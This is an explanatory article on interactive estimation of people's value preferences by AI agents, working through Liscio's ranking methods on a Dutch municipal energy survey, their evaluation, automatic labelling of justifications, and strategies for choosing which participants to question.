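# Interactive estimation of value preferences: how an AI agent can ask people about their priorities and revise its estimate

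## What the method is and why it was proposed

Interactive estimation of value preferences is a method for an AI agent to estimate how a person ranks values such as cost, nature or self-determination. The agent forms a first estimate from what the person has chosen and said, asks the person about it, and revises it during the conversation. Enrico Liscio (2024) proposed the method in *Context-Specific Value Inference via Hybrid Intelligence*, his doctoral dissertation at Delft University of Technology.

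A single choice is weak evidence of a person's values. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a woman who has installed solar panels on her roof. She may have done so for sustainability, for economic efficiency, for both, or for neither. Perhaps, for example, she wanted to stop depending on the energy company.

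This difference matters in practice to a government drafting a subsidy. If most owners bought their solar panels to save money, cutting the subsidy will probably stop the buying. Those who bought them to help the climate may keep buying at a small loss, and are likely to have views on wind turbines and insulation too. This is roughly why Liscio and colleagues want policy-makers to know which trade-offs influenced people, as well as which option they picked. They argue that value preferences tend to be stable over time, so the knowledge is also useful for later decisions of the same kind.

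### Values, rankings and context

A value is an abstract standard that a person uses to judge options. Much of the research on values starts from the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023) describes values as applying across situations. Honesty, for example, can matter at work, in sport and among friends, whereas an attitude concerns one object or situation. Schwartz also holds that almost any action involves several values at once. Going to church may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence but conflict with pleasure, stimulation and self-direction. The trade-off among these values guides the action, with each value weighted by its relevance to the action and its importance to the person.

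Learning that the panel owner values sustainability therefore helps an agent little, because most people value it to some degree. The agent needs to know her value preferences, meaning the relative importance she gives to the values that matter for the decision. A value ranking orders these values from most to least important, with ties allowed.

Liscio defines a ranking as a relation ⪰ over a set of values, where *a* ⪰ *b* means that *a* is at least as important to the person as *b*. If *b* ⪰ *a* also holds, the two values tie (*a* ∼ *b*); otherwise *a* ranks strictly above *b* (*a* ≻ *b*). The relation is transitive, so a person who puts cost above nature and nature above self-determination must also put cost above self-determination. It is also total, meaning that any two values can be compared. Liscio concedes that real people may find some values impossible to compare and treats the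 total order as a first simplification. Because a total ranking cannot record "don't know", a tie may mean either that the person weighs two values equally or that there was too little evidence to order them (an undefined preference).

The way a person ranks the same values can also change with context, meaning the features of the decision they face. Liscio's example is the debate over mask mandates, where people who rank freedom and safety differently end up on different sides. But someone who generally puts freedom first may put safety first during a pandemic. This is in slight tension with the claim that value preferences are stable over time. Both can be true if a person's priorities are stable within one kind of decision but differ between kinds. In that case, an estimate is valid only for the kind of decision that produced it.

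The evidence for an estimate comes from stakeholders, the people affected by a decision or consulted about it. A stakeholder makes a choice, by picking an option or dividing points among several, and may add a justification, the reason for the choice in words. (Some of the papers call this a "motivation".) Liscio wants both because people often leave their priorities implicit in what they do and usually express them through language. If the panel owner says that she was sick of the bills, economic efficiency moves up in her ranking. Seeing the panels on her roof would not have been enough to move it up. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, drawn from the answers and reasons of more than 700 people in four Asian cultures. Two participants agreed that media companies should be held responsible for spreading misinformation,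 but the one from Singapore cared about whether information is accurate and verifiable, while the one from China cared about public safety and social order.

### How a value questionnaire works

An older way to learn people's priorities is to ask about them directly with a standard questionnaire. One of the best known is Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire. The European Social Survey, a cross-national survey run every two years since 2002, has included a 21-item version. GESIS, a German social science institute, documents the questionnaire's wording and scoring.

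An interviewer reads out short descriptions of imaginary people, and after each one the respondent rates how similar that person is to them, from 1 ("very much like me") to 6 ("not like me at all"). One portrait describes somebody who "strongly believes that people should care for nature", and another describes somebody who finds it important to be rich and wants a lot of money and expensive things. Schwartz (2021) explains in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* that asking about the importance of "equality" or "wealth" assumes respondents have already put their values into abstract words, whereas the portraits only require them to recognise their values when they compare themselves with someone else.

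The 21 portraits cover ten broad values. Three portraits measure universalism, which covers tolerance, equality and the protection of nature, and two measure each of the other values. To score the answers, an analyst reverses the scale so that a higher number means greater importance, then averages the items for each value. Suppose the panel owner answers 2, 3 and 1 to the universalism portraits (equal treatment, listening to people who are different, caring for nature). Reversed, these become 5, 4 and 6, which average 5.0. Her answers to the two power portraits (being rich, getting respect) are 5 and 4, which become 2 and 3 and average 2.5.

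The analyst then turns the scores into priorities by subtracting each person's mean across all 21 items, because some respondents see themselves in nearly every portrait and others in hardly any. If the panel owner's mean is 4.2, her centred scores are +0.8 for universalism and −1.7 for power. These scores measure how much each value matters to her compared with her other values, and this relative importance is what bears on attitudes and behaviour.

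The questionnaire is quick and cheap to run. Nine in ten respondents finish the 21 items within two to five minutes, and researchers can compare whole countries because everyone answers the same questions. For the solar panels, though, the result is only modestly useful. The universalism score mixes care for nature with fairness and open-mindedness, and there is no score for economic efficiency. The closest is power, but wanting to be rich is a poor proxy for wanting a lower bill. Schwartz's 57-item version treats protecting nature as a separate value, but it has no item for thrift either.

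In *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023) raise three objections to questionnaires. They argue that general lists of values are too generic for practical use, that direct questions about values often draw incomplete and hypothetical answers that do not match what people do in real life, and that the surveys do not tie the priorities they measure to any context. Recent work by Yao and colleagues supports the last point. They compared people's questionnaire profiles with the priorities the same people gave in concrete situations, and found that the profiles ordered pairs of values correctly about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

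Schwartz deliberately left context out because he wanted to measure values that hold across situations, and answers to items about particular issues shift with the news. An older four-item scale sorted people into "materialists" and "postmaterialists", partly by whether they gave priority to fighting rising prices. Schwartz cites a study in which researchers replaced that item with one on creating jobs, and the number of materialists changed substantially. The jobs item produced more materialists when unemployment was high, and the prices item produced more when inflation was high. Schwartz treats this as measurement error, but it may be close to the information a policy-maker needs to find out what people care about in a particular decision in a particular year.

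The disagreement is partly about purpose. Schwartz accepts that people's priorities in a given situation may vary around their general ones, and he notes that researchers can reword the instructions to ask about values in a particular context, such as work or family. But researchers then have to choose the context in advance, and the answers can't show which feature of a situation would make a respondent reorder her values.

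Schwartz also calls it "hazardous" to infer basic values from responses to specific attitude and opinion items, because several values may lie behind any one response. The same problem arises when inferring values from a purchase of solar panels. He says researchers who work from such items have to ask a great many of them across many areas of life and look for consistency, which takes more questions than the European Social Survey had room for and may still fail. He instead measures the basic values themselves with the portraits, while Liscio asks the person for a reason.

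### Where estimation fits

Finding out what people value involves more than ranking. In their 2023 paper Liscio and colleagues call the whole task value inference and divide it into three steps, each with a question of its own:

- Identification: which values are relevant to this context?
- Estimation: how does each stakeholder prioritise them?
- Aggregation: what do the individual rankings add up to for society as a whole?

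In the subsidy case, identification would produce a list of values, such as sustainability, economic efficiency and independence from suppliers. Estimation would work out how each stakeholder, including the panel owner, ranks those values. Aggregation would combine the rankings, and whoever does it has to decide what a fair combination is. They could, for example, choose the ranking closest to the majority or the one that minimizes the distance to the most dissatisfied person.

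Interactive estimation of value preferences is a method for the estimation step. It starts from an agreed list of values and stops at one person's ranking, so it inherits whatever went wrong with the list: if nobody thought to include independence from suppliers, no ranking will show that the panel owner cared about it most. (The dissertation cuts the task slightly differently. Its three steps are identification, classification and estimation, where classification means detecting which values a written justification expresses, and Liscio treats aggregation separately in a later chapter.)

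The framework already allowed for conversation in 2023. In the short companion summary *Inferring Values via Hybrid Intelligence*, Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023) argue that computation alone is unlikely to give good estimates, because people's value preferences are often implicit even to themselves. An agent can help by asking people why they took a specific action. The longer paper illustrates this with a fictional citizen, Amber, taking part in an online deliberation about COVID-19 rules. When her agent's estimate of her values looks odd, the agent considers why. If the reason is that she has said too little, it asks her to justify a particular upvote.

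### The 2024 proposal

In his dissertation, Liscio uses this point to criticize his own work. He had built methods that estimate a ranking from choices and justifications together, and had tried them on a 2020 survey about energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. Unlike a general questionnaire, these methods tie the estimate to a real decision. But in section 8.1.3, Liscio writes that his approach, like a questionnaire, "offers a static glimpse" of people's value preferences. Participants made and explained their choices only once. Nobody could ask them to clarify an unclear answer, and they could not object to the resulting ranking.

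Liscio observes that language models can now hold conversations about abstract matters such as emotions and values. He therefore envisions agents that ask stakeholders for feedback and adjust the estimate as they go, and he names three advantages. He does not give the wording of the questions, but an agent might ask the owner of the solar panels questions like these.

One advantage of asking stakeholders about their priorities is that they could explain how context changes them. For example, the agent could ask a stakeholder, "You put saving money first when you bought the panels. Would you still put it first for a wind farm outside your village, and what would make the difference?" She could then say what in the situation changes her priorities, and the agent would no longer have to guess it by comparing two decisions.

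A person might say they bought solar panels for the climate but have chosen the cheapest ones on offer. An agent could ask them how much weight to give their choices and how much to give their reasons when the two conflict. Liscio's survey methods apply the same rule to everyone, prioritizing justifications over conflicting choices. He now suggests that the right balance depends on the person and the decision, and that stakeholders should be able to set it themselves.

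*"You said that you wanted lower bills and to stop depending on the energy company. I can't tell which mattered more. Can you say more about why you went ahead?"* The agent has found an undefined preference and asks for another justification to settle it, much as Amber's agent does. A one-time survey would have to leave the tie unresolved or break it by a fixed rule.

Some of these questions avoid the complaint about questionnaires better than others. A request for more reasons refers to something the owner actually did, whereas the wind farm is hypothetical. "How much should I go by each?" is about as abstract as anything in Schwartz's portraits, and probably more so. Liscio stresses that people find it hard to reason about their values, so they may not be able to say how much their actions should count relative to their words. In a dialogue, though, the agent can at least follow a vague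 answer with a more concrete question.

The dissertation proposes this method but contains no experiment in which an agent talks to a stakeholder and corrects a ranking in response. Liscio and his colleagues applied their methods to a survey that had already ended, and they compared the results with the judgments of two outside evaluators rather than those of the participants. The evaluators read a participant's choices and justifications and compared pairs of values on that person's behalf, and the researchers counted how often each method agreed with them. They leave direct feedback from participants to future work. Liscio knew of only one earlier attempt to build a conversational agent that corrects mistaken estimates of a person's values. He writes that a working system would still need, among other things, a way to adapt the language model to how a particular person talks about values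 and a strategy for updating the ranking when that person clarifies something.

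## A first estimate from choices and justifications

An agent needs a first estimate before it can ask anyone to correct it. Liscio and colleagues tried five methods for producing one on the 2020 survey in Súdwest-Fryslân (the energy survey). The methods use little more than addition, so we can follow one participant's answers to a ranking. The ranking depends partly on those answers and a good deal on how the researchers set up the calculation.

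### The energy survey

The municipality wanted residents to help shape its energy policy, partly to avoid the resistance that earlier sustainable energy projects had met. It asked what they found important for future decisions, and 1,376 people answered by dividing 100 points among six options:

1. The municipality takes the lead and "unburdens" residents (29 points on average).
2. Residents do it themselves (22 points).
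3. The market decides (9 points).
4. Large-scale generation takes place in a small number of places (15 points).
5. The municipality focuses on storage and becomes the battery of the Netherlands (13 points).
6. The municipality becomes a major energy supplier for the rest of the country (5 points).

According to *Energy in Súdwest-Fryslân*, TU Delft's summary of the results, the designers wrote these options to provoke reactions, not as concrete plans. The survey then invited participants to explain the points they gave each option. 876 people did so at least once, writing 3,229 justifications in total. The other 500 explained nothing, so for more than a third of the participants an agent would have only their choices to work from.

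The organisers recruited people through newspapers, social media, letters to 10,000 households and a market research agency. People who volunteered gave more points to the residents' option than those drawn at random. This difference would matter most for adding up opinions across the municipality, but it also affects individual estimates, because the methods use everyone's justifications to decide which values belong to which option.

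*Participatory Value Evaluation as a Tool for Value Extraction and Opinion Mining* (Kaptein, 2020) describes how four annotators first identified the values in the justifications. They began without a list of values and noted any values or related keywords they recognised, staying close to the participants' own words. This produced 589 different labels, of which 121 occurred at least three times. The annotators grouped these 121 into 17 values and added one more when later batches showed it was missing.

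The annotators often disagreed about which values a justification expressed. Their average Cohen's kappa was 0.42, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.58 for leadership, one of the easier values to spot. Kaptein suggests that one annotator might label a value when 70% sure and another only when 90% sure, and that annotators may also read their own values into the text. The methods below take these labels as given.

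Liscio and colleagues kept five of the 18 values:

- cost-effectiveness: money must be well spent, without waste;
- nature and landscape: the environment matters, and so does preserving the Frisian landscape;
- leadership: somebody, often the municipality, has to take charge;
- cooperation: residents, groups and organisations work together;
- self-determination: residents can make their own decisions about renewable energy and carry them out.

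They wanted a manageable demonstration, so they dropped every value with fewer than 250 annotations. They also dropped "necessity", which had 431, because they did not consider it a well-formulated value. The remaining five account for a little under half of all the annotations. Fairness in sharing benefits and burdens is among the missing values, although TU Delft lists worries about it among the survey's six main conclusions. (People raised it mostly in answer to a separate question about their concerns.)

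### The value-option matrix

Participants gave points to options, but the agent needs a ranking of values. Liscio and colleagues link options to values with a value-option matrix, which has a 1 where a value is relevant to an option and a 0 where it is not. They count a value as relevant to an option if at least 20 justifications for that option, across all participants, are labeled with the value. The table below shows the matrix, with the number of annotations in brackets.

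| Value | 1. Municipality | 2. Residents | 3. Market | 4. Few large sites | 5. Storage | 6. Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 1 (90) | 1 (85) | 1 (102) | 1 (85) | 1 (89) | 1 (58) |
| Nature and landscape | 1 (50) | 1 (29) | 0 (11) | 1 (269) | 1 (27) | 1 (47) |
| Leadership | 1 (349) | 1 (40) | 1 (42) | 0 (13) | 0 (11) | 0 (3) |
| Cooperation | 1 (80) | 1 (131) | 1 (35) | 0 (17) | 0 (13) | 1 (31) |
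| Self-determination | 1 (35) | 1 (305) | 0 (7) | 0 (8) | 1 (20) | 0 (16) |

Every participant starts with this same matrix, and two of the methods then adjust it to the individual. Liscio and colleagues note that an agent could start from something more personal, such as the participant's own description of their priorities or the results of an earlier consultation.

The rule removes large differences in the number of annotations. Self-determination has 305 for the residents' option and exactly 20 for storage, and both become a 1. The matrix also doesn't record whether an option supports a value or goes against it. Points for becoming the country's energy supplier count in favour of nature and landscape because 47 justifications for that option were labelled with that value, yet other participants feared that the option would ruin the landscape. Liscio and colleagues acknowledge that a choice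 can go against a value, and that their methods would need to change to record this.

### Five methods and one participant

Suppose a participant gives 30 points to the municipality, 40 to residents, 10 to the market, 20 to a few large sites, and none to the last two options. (Liscio and colleagues use the same points in one of their illustrations.) Suppose also that she justifies only two of these choices, in words invented for this example. For the municipality she writes, "They should get everyone round the table so that we do this together," which an annotator labels as cooperation. For the residents' option she writes, "Our village should decide for itself," which the annotator labels as self-determination.

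The simplest method uses choices only (C). A value's score is the sum of the points she gave to the options for which it has a 1:

score(*v*) = Σ VO(*v*, *o*) × points(*o*), summed over all options *o*,

where VO is the value-option matrix. Cost-effectiveness is relevant everywhere and collects all 100 points. Nature misses the 10 points for the market and gets 90. Leadership and cooperation both miss the 20 points for large sites and get 80 each. Self-determination collects only from the municipality and residents' options, which gives it 70. Her estimated ranking is therefore cost-effectiveness ≻ nature ≻ leadership ∼ cooperation ≻ self-determination.

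Her points determine very little of this order. All five values are relevant to the municipality and residents' options, so the 70 points she gave those two options raise every value's score by 70, and only her other 30 points affect the order. This would be a common problem in the survey, since participants gave the same two options about half their points on average.

The matrix also fixes much of the values' order in advance. No value can rank above cost-effectiveness, because every point a participant assigns counts toward it. Self-determination can never rank above nature, because nature is relevant to every option for which self-determination is relevant. For the same reason, leadership can never rank above cooperation. So for six of the ten pairs of values, choices alone can only rank one particular value higher or produce a tie.

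The estimate also depends on the threshold. If Liscio and colleagues had required 30 annotations instead of 20, nature would no longer have been linked to the residents' option, where it has 29. The participant's score for nature would have fallen from 90 to 50, moving it from second place to last.

The justifications-only method (M) ignores the points and counts how often the participant's justifications mention each value. She mentions cooperation and self-determination once each, so these two tie at the top and the other three tie at the bottom. This ranking reflects what she wrote, but it contains little detail. The method also gives a reason for a 40-point choice the same weight as a reason for a 1-point choice, even though she liked the 40-point option much more.

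The other three methods combine evidence from choices and justifications. When the two conflict, Liscio and colleagues give priority to the justifications, following the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that people who value something treat it as a reason when they deliberate.

Using justifications as tie-breakers (TB) is the most cautious way to do this. If two values tie and the participant mentions only one of them, that one moves ahead. Here the only change is that cooperation moves above leadership. Self-determination stays last, even though she gave it as her reason for the option she liked best.

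A stronger method (MC) lets justifications override choices. It identifies cases where a value the participant mentions in explaining an option ranks below a value she never mentions. Liscio and colleagues take this as a sign that the matrix is wrong about her. They change the unmentioned value's entry for that option from 1 to 0, repeat this for every such conflict, and recalculate the scores.

She mentions cooperation in her justification for the municipality. Cost-effectiveness and nature rank above cooperation and she never mentions either, so both lose the 30 points from that option. She mentions self-determination, which had ranked last, in her justification for the residents' option. Cost-effectiveness, nature and leadership rank above self-determination and she never mentions them, so each loses 40 points. Cooperation also ranks above it, but keeps its points because she mentions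 it elsewhere. The new scores are 30 for cost-effectiveness, 20 for nature, 40 for leadership, 80 for cooperation and 70 for self-determination.

Cooperation and self-determination now lead, as her text would suggest. But leadership has passed cost-effectiveness, although she mentioned neither. Leadership had been tied with cooperation, so it did not rank *above* cooperation and kept its 30 points from the municipality option, while cost-effectiveness lost them. If leadership had started one point higher, it would have lost those points too and finished last. A policy-maker could not tell from the ranking that leadership's position depended on a tie.

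The paper's text and its printed pseudocode also differ. In the text, only values missing from all of the participant's justifications lose points, but the pseudocode omits that condition. Under the pseudocode, cooperation loses its 40 points from the residents' option because it ranks above self-determination and is absent from the justification for that option. It ends with 40 points instead of 80 and ties with leadership, which she never mentioned. The version in the text fits the method's stated aim better. Liscio and colleagues released their code in 2023, so readers can check which version it implements.

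The remaining method (MO) resolves conflicts between justifications. The participant's reason for choosing the municipality suggests that cooperation matters more to her than self-determination, but her reason for choosing the residents' option suggests the opposite, and a single ranking cannot include both orders. The method therefore treats each value as relevant only to the option she used it to justify. Self-determination loses its 30 points from the municipality and cooperation loses its 40 from the residents, which leaves both with 40. Cost-effectiveness, nature and leadership keep their 100, 90 and 80 because they appear in no justification.

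On its own this is a strange result, since the only two values she bothered to mention are now at the bottom. It makes more sense as preparation for another method. Liscio and colleagues therefore also tested a combination, in which they first resolve conflicts between justifications, then let justifications override choices, and finally break any ties. (They tried swapping the first two steps and got consistently worse results.)

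For this participant, the combination also happens to remove the accidental result for leadership. Leadership ranks above cooperation after the first step, so in the second step it loses its points from both explained options, as cost-effectiveness and nature do. The final scores are 30, 20, 10, 40 and 40.

| Method | Estimated ranking for the example participant |
|---|---|
| Choices only (C) | cost-effectiveness ≻ nature ≻ leadership ∼ cooperation ≻ self-determination |
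| Justifications only (M) | cooperation ∼ self-determination ≻ cost-effectiveness ∼ nature ∼ leadership |
| Justifications as tie-breakers (TB) | cost-effectiveness ≻ nature ≻ cooperation ≻ leadership ≻ self-determination |
| Justifications override choices (MC, as in the text) | cooperation ≻ self-determination ≻ leadership ≻ cost-effectiveness ≻ nature |
| Conflicts between justifications (MO) | cost-effectiveness ≻ nature ≻ leadership ≻ cooperation ∼ self-determination |
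| Combination (MO, then MC, then TB) | cooperation ∼ self-determination ≻ cost-effectiveness ≻ nature ≻ leadership |

The combined ranking has the same top two values as the ranking from justifications alone. Her choices only order the other three values, based on the 30 points she never explained. The tie at the top is also partly a coincidence. Cooperation has 30 points from the municipality option and 10 from the market option, and self-determination has 40 from the residents' option. If she had given the market 11 points and large sites 19, cooperation would have come first, although nothing she wrote suggests that she chose the market for the sake of cooperation.

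The adjustments only turn ones into zeros. The starting matrix has 21 ones, and the combination leaves an average of about 16 per survey participant (13 in the example). Liscio and colleagues warn that a matrix could become too empty to be useful if it starts with fewer ones or if an agent keeps adjusting it over several rounds of deliberation.

### How the estimates compared with human judgement

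To find out which method worked best, Liscio and colleagues compared the rankings with the judgments of the two outside evaluators, who knew the survey and had some background in values. The evaluators did not see the rankings or a description of the methods. For each participant, they considered up to four pairs of values and judged that one value mattered more to that person, that both mattered equally, or that there was too little information to tell.

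The two evaluators made 1,047 comparisons and answered "I do not know" in more than a quarter of them, which left 766. In 269 cases, both had judged the same pair for the same participant. They agreed in only 122 of these (45%), with a kappa of 0.247. So two informed people who read the same answers disagreed about the participant's priorities more often than they agreed, even though they could have said they didn't know.

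Liscio and colleagues mainly compared the methods on the 122 cases in which the evaluators agreed. The combined method matched the evaluators 2.64 times as often as choices alone. Justifications alone did almost as well as the combined method, and letting justifications override choices also clearly beat choices alone. Resolving conflicts between justifications, when used by itself, did slightly worse than choices alone, which is unsurprising given how it treats the values a participant mentions.

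*Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System* (Siebert, Liscio and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the study, reported a larger advantage. It gave the figure as 3.31, from the same number of comparisons. Its matrix marked cooperation as relevant to large sites based on 17 annotations, although the study's rule required 20. The 2025 paper corrects this, which may explain part of the drop. In the running example, the incorrect entry would have raised cooperation's choices-only score from 80 to 100, moving it from joint third place to joint first.

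The result supports asking people for reasons, but the figure of 2.64 overstates how general the advantage is. Choices alone were a weak baseline because the matrix settles most pairs in advance. Since no method can match more than 100% of the agreed answers, choices alone matched at most 38% of them. The estimates for leadership show how much the matrix limits what choices can reveal. On average, justifications alone put leadership first among the five values, while choices alone put it last or joint last. Most of the justifications that mention leadership explain the municipality option, the most popular of the six, but points for that option raise all five values equally. A matrix that recorded *how strongly* each value was tied to each option might have made choices look much more informative.

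The researchers also drew the pairs from cases where the methods produced different rankings. This is a sensible way to tell methods apart with limited time, but the ratio describes only those pairs. The gap would probably be smaller across all pairs, including those where every method gives the same answer.

A more basic problem is that the evaluators were not the participants. They may well have relied on the written sentences more than on the points, as the winning methods do. If so, the test favored methods whose estimates match an outsider's reading of the answers. Such estimates are somewhat useful, because they are more likely to make sense to the participant when an agent presents them. But the test does not show that the example participant puts cooperation above cost. She might have taken cost for granted and so not written about it.

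### Labelling the justifications automatically

All of these rankings depend on justifications that people labelled by hand. Kaptein estimates that this labelling takes about five hours per 100 participants, or some 65 hours for the whole survey. An agent has to label justifications in seconds during a conversation. Kaptein's early attempt at automatic labelling, which represented words as numbers based on the words that appear near them, got between 11% and 19% of the labels right across the 18 values.

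Liscio and colleagues did better with RobBERT, a Dutch language model that they trained on the labelled justifications to recognise the five selected values. It reached an F1 score of 0.64, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the model finds. Translating the justifications into English and training two English models on them made almost no difference (0.65).

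Such errors matter for estimation to the extent that they change the rankings. Liscio and colleagues measured this change with the Kemeny distance, which compares two rankings pair by pair. A pair in opposite order adds 2 to the distance, and a pair tied in only one ranking adds 1, so the maximum for five values is 20. For the combined method, rankings from predicted labels and rankings from human labels were 1.88 apart on average, or roughly one reversed pair per participant. The standard deviation was 2.88, so many rankings probably hardly changed while others changed a lot.

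One mistake can do this in the running example. Suppose the model fails to recognise cooperation in "They should get everyone round the table". The participant now appears to mention only self-determination, and the combined method gives scores of 60, 50, 40, 40 and 70. Self-determination comes first, and cooperation drops from joint first to joint last. The Kemeny distance from the correct ranking is 6. This kind of error especially affects people who write few justifications, because their estimate depends heavily on each label.

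RobBERT also needed thousands of justifications that people had already labelled, and a consultation on a new subject would have none. An agent could collect labels by asking selected participants to check its interpretation of what they wrote, or it could use a general language model that needs only instructions and a list of values.

Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues (2025), in *Taking a SEAT*, tried the second approach on 50 justifications from the energy survey. They asked five computer science students to label the values in each one, then tested how well Llama 3.1, a small open model with 8 billion parameters, could predict each student's labels. Given only the justification and the list of values, the model reached an average F1 of 0.217. When the prompt also showed how the student had judged the sentiment, emotion, argument and topic of that justification and nine similar ones, the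 average rose to about 0.35. The highest score was 0.444, for the student who knew most about values.

These scores are low partly because there was little agreement to learn from. The five students agreed reasonably well on topics but hardly at all on values (a kappa of 0.014). Kaptein's annotators had reached 0.42 on the same survey. The two figures come from different versions of kappa and different samples, but the difference in procedure probably matters more. Kaptein's team built its list of values from the justifications and discussed difficult cases, whereas the students chose from 54 general values, later grouped into 20, and were told to follow their own perspective. A short list of values made for the decision at hand may help an agent more than a better model would.

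A larger model alone does not seem to solve the problem either. In *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) tested models on sentences from news articles and political manifestos, using 19 values from Schwartz's theory. A small model trained on the task reached an F1 of 0.314, averaged over the values. The best of three general models, with between 12 and 123 billion parameters, reached 0.241 without any training examples. Yeste and Rosso describe the general models' scores as a floor because they did not try worked examples or step-by-step reasoning. The models were also well behind the best available in late 2026. The general models improved when the prompt included definitions and distinctions that fitted the sentence, but not reliably when it included more of the surrounding document, and the same may be true for an agent.

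*Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Two language models jointly chose the main value in each of 1,000 Russian texts, and two people then independently labelled each text. A person's label matched the models' choice 78% of the time, while the two people matched each other 62% of the time. The task was easier than labelling survey answers, because each text received exactly one of ten values. Still, the result suggests that language models can agree with a typical reader about as often as another reader would.

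*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) describes a labeller, built on two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, that also records whether a text supports or opposes each value. On 240 examples, its agreement with human annotators was about 0.62 (kappa), compared with 0.75 between two humans deciding only whether a value was present. Such labels would add the direction, support or opposition, that the value-option matrix lacks. If someone wrote that she gave points to large wind parks even though they would spoil the view, the agent could record that her choice went against nature and landscape.

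Even a very good labeller will encounter sentences that people interpret differently. "Our village should decide for itself" could express self-determination, cooperation among neighbours, or distrust of the municipality. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025) reports that models can learn to identify such arguments, and that predicting the disagreement directly works much better than inferring it from predicted value labels. An agent with this ability could ask the writer whether its reading is right before one doubtful label changes its estimate of how she ranks her values.

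## Choosing whom to ask and what to ask first

An agent can't ask every stakeholder everything, because people tire of questions. *Exhaustive or Exhausting?*, a study of household surveys lasting two to three hours, measured this fatigue by randomising the order of questions. An extra hour of survey time raised the probability that a respondent would skip a question by 10% to 64%. The skipped items also distorted the totals, and recorded spending on food fell by 25%. An energy consultation takes minutes, but the effect was about as large in phone surveys of people who already knew the questions. This suggests that mental effort plays a part.

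Some people will not answer. More than a third of the participants in the energy survey gave no reasons for their choices, and a follow-up question would probably get fewer answers. The agent therefore has to decide whom to approach and what to ask them first.

### Active learning and the disambiguation strategy

Active learning trains a model with few labels by choosing which examples people should label. Researchers train the model on a small labelled set and use it to predict labels for the remaining examples. They pick a batch of these by some rule, have a person label them, and train the model again. A common rule is uncertainty sampling, which picks the examples the model is least sure about. If the model gives one justification a 50% chance of expressing cooperation and another a 98% chance, uncertainty sampling picks the 50% one first.

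Liscio and colleagues wanted a rule based on more than the classifier, since labelling justifications is only a means of estimating rankings. In their disambiguation strategy, the agent computes two rankings for every participant whose justifications have no confirmed labels, one from choices alone and one from the values that the classifier predicts for the justifications. The agent first asks the people whose two rankings differ most whether it has interpreted their justifications correctly. Their answers become training data, so a correction from one participant can improve the estimates for all the others.

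The idea is that the largest disagreements probably come from the largest mistakes. But a disagreement may also be genuine, because people do not always act on the values they express, and they may connect an option with different values than the researchers did. In such cases, Liscio and colleagues propose that the agent invite the participant to reflect, and perhaps to change her points or add a reason. Their experiment tests only the check on labels.

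They measure the disagreement between the two rankings with the Kemeny distance, in which a reversed pair of values counts 2 and a pair tied in only one ranking counts 1. In the running example, the participant's choices gave cost-effectiveness ≻ nature ≻ leadership ∼ cooperation ≻ self-determination. Her two justifications gave cooperation ∼ self-determination ≻ cost-effectiveness ∼ nature ∼ leadership. Five of the ten pairs are reversed, which adds 10: cost-effectiveness and nature are each reversed with both cooperation and self-determination, and leadership is reversed with self-determination. The other five pairs are each tied in only one ranking, which adds 5. The distance is 15 out of a possible 20, so the agent would approach her early.

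Asking her what she meant by her justifications would teach the agent little about her ranking. In the example, their labels are already correct, so she would confirm them and the distance would still be 15. Much of that distance comes from the value-option matrix, which never lets another value rank above cost-effectiveness, and questions about her wording can't change that.

The distance also does not distinguish disagreement from silence. If she had divided her points in the same way but mentioned none of the five values, they would all tie in her justifications-only ranking and the distance would be 9, although she had contradicted nothing. If someone else gives all 100 points to the municipality and explains this without mentioning any of the values, all five tie in both rankings and the distance is 0. The agent then puts this person last, even though it has no information about their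 priorities.

### What the experiment found

Liscio and colleagues tested the strategy on the energy survey. They divided the participants who had written justifications into ten parts and ran the procedure ten times, each time holding back a different part for testing. The classifier started with the labelled justifications of 10% of the available participants. In each of five rounds, the strategy then selected another 39 people (5%) and added their labelled justifications to the training data.

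They compared this with two alternatives. One picked 39 participants at random in each round. The other used uncertainty sampling to pick 145 justifications per round, regardless of who had written them. After each round, the researchers measured how well the classifier labelled the test participants' justifications and how far the resulting rankings were from those produced with a classifier trained on all the data.

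The three strategies did not differ significantly. Each brought the classifier close to its best F1 score of 0.64 with about 30% of the justifications, and the rankings improved at a similar pace. With about 15% of the justifications, uncertainty sampling gave slightly worse rankings than the other two, but Liscio and colleagues consider the gap too small to support a conclusion.

They suggest two reasons for the null result. The first is that the quality of the rankings depends largely on the quality of the classifier, and on such a small dataset the classifier learned about equally fast from any selection. They cite an earlier comparison of active learning methods for similar language models, in which no method was best on every dataset and some did no better than random selection. The second is that the distance between a person's two rankings was a poor guide to whom to ask. Even with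 human labels, the two rankings were 8.0 apart on average, with a standard deviation of 3.5, so a large distance was normal in this survey and did not identify the people for whom the classifier was wrong.

The disambiguation strategy also tended to select people who had written fewer justifications than average. Their justifications-only rankings contained many ties, which put these rankings far from their choices-only rankings. The strategies performed equally well when the researchers plotted progress against the number of labelled justifications. But the disambiguation strategy got fewer justifications from each person, so it probably needed to contact more people to reach the same accuracy. People who wrote little the first time may also be the least willing to answer a follow-up.

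The experiment couldn't show this, because no participant answered any questions. When the strategy selected someone to ask, the researchers looked up the labels that Kaptein's annotators had already given that person's justifications. Every question therefore got an immediate answer, and no one could refuse or dispute an annotator's reading. Liscio and colleagues also warn that selecting people with the largest inconsistencies could train the classifier on unusual or careless answers. A live test might favour the strategy, since only the person who wrote a justification knows for certain what they meant, or it might show that the selected people don't reply.

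More recent work has had better results by selecting typical people. *Whom to Query for What* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that picks a question and a small group of respondents in each round. A language model estimates which question would most reduce the uncertainty about everyone's other answers. A second model places people with similar backgrounds and answers close together, and the system questions the person at the centre of each cluster. It then predicts the answers of the people it did not ask. On an American election survey, with 10% of respondents answering in each round, the system predicted answers to unseen questions 17.1% better than the strongest alternative after one round and 12.6% better after four.

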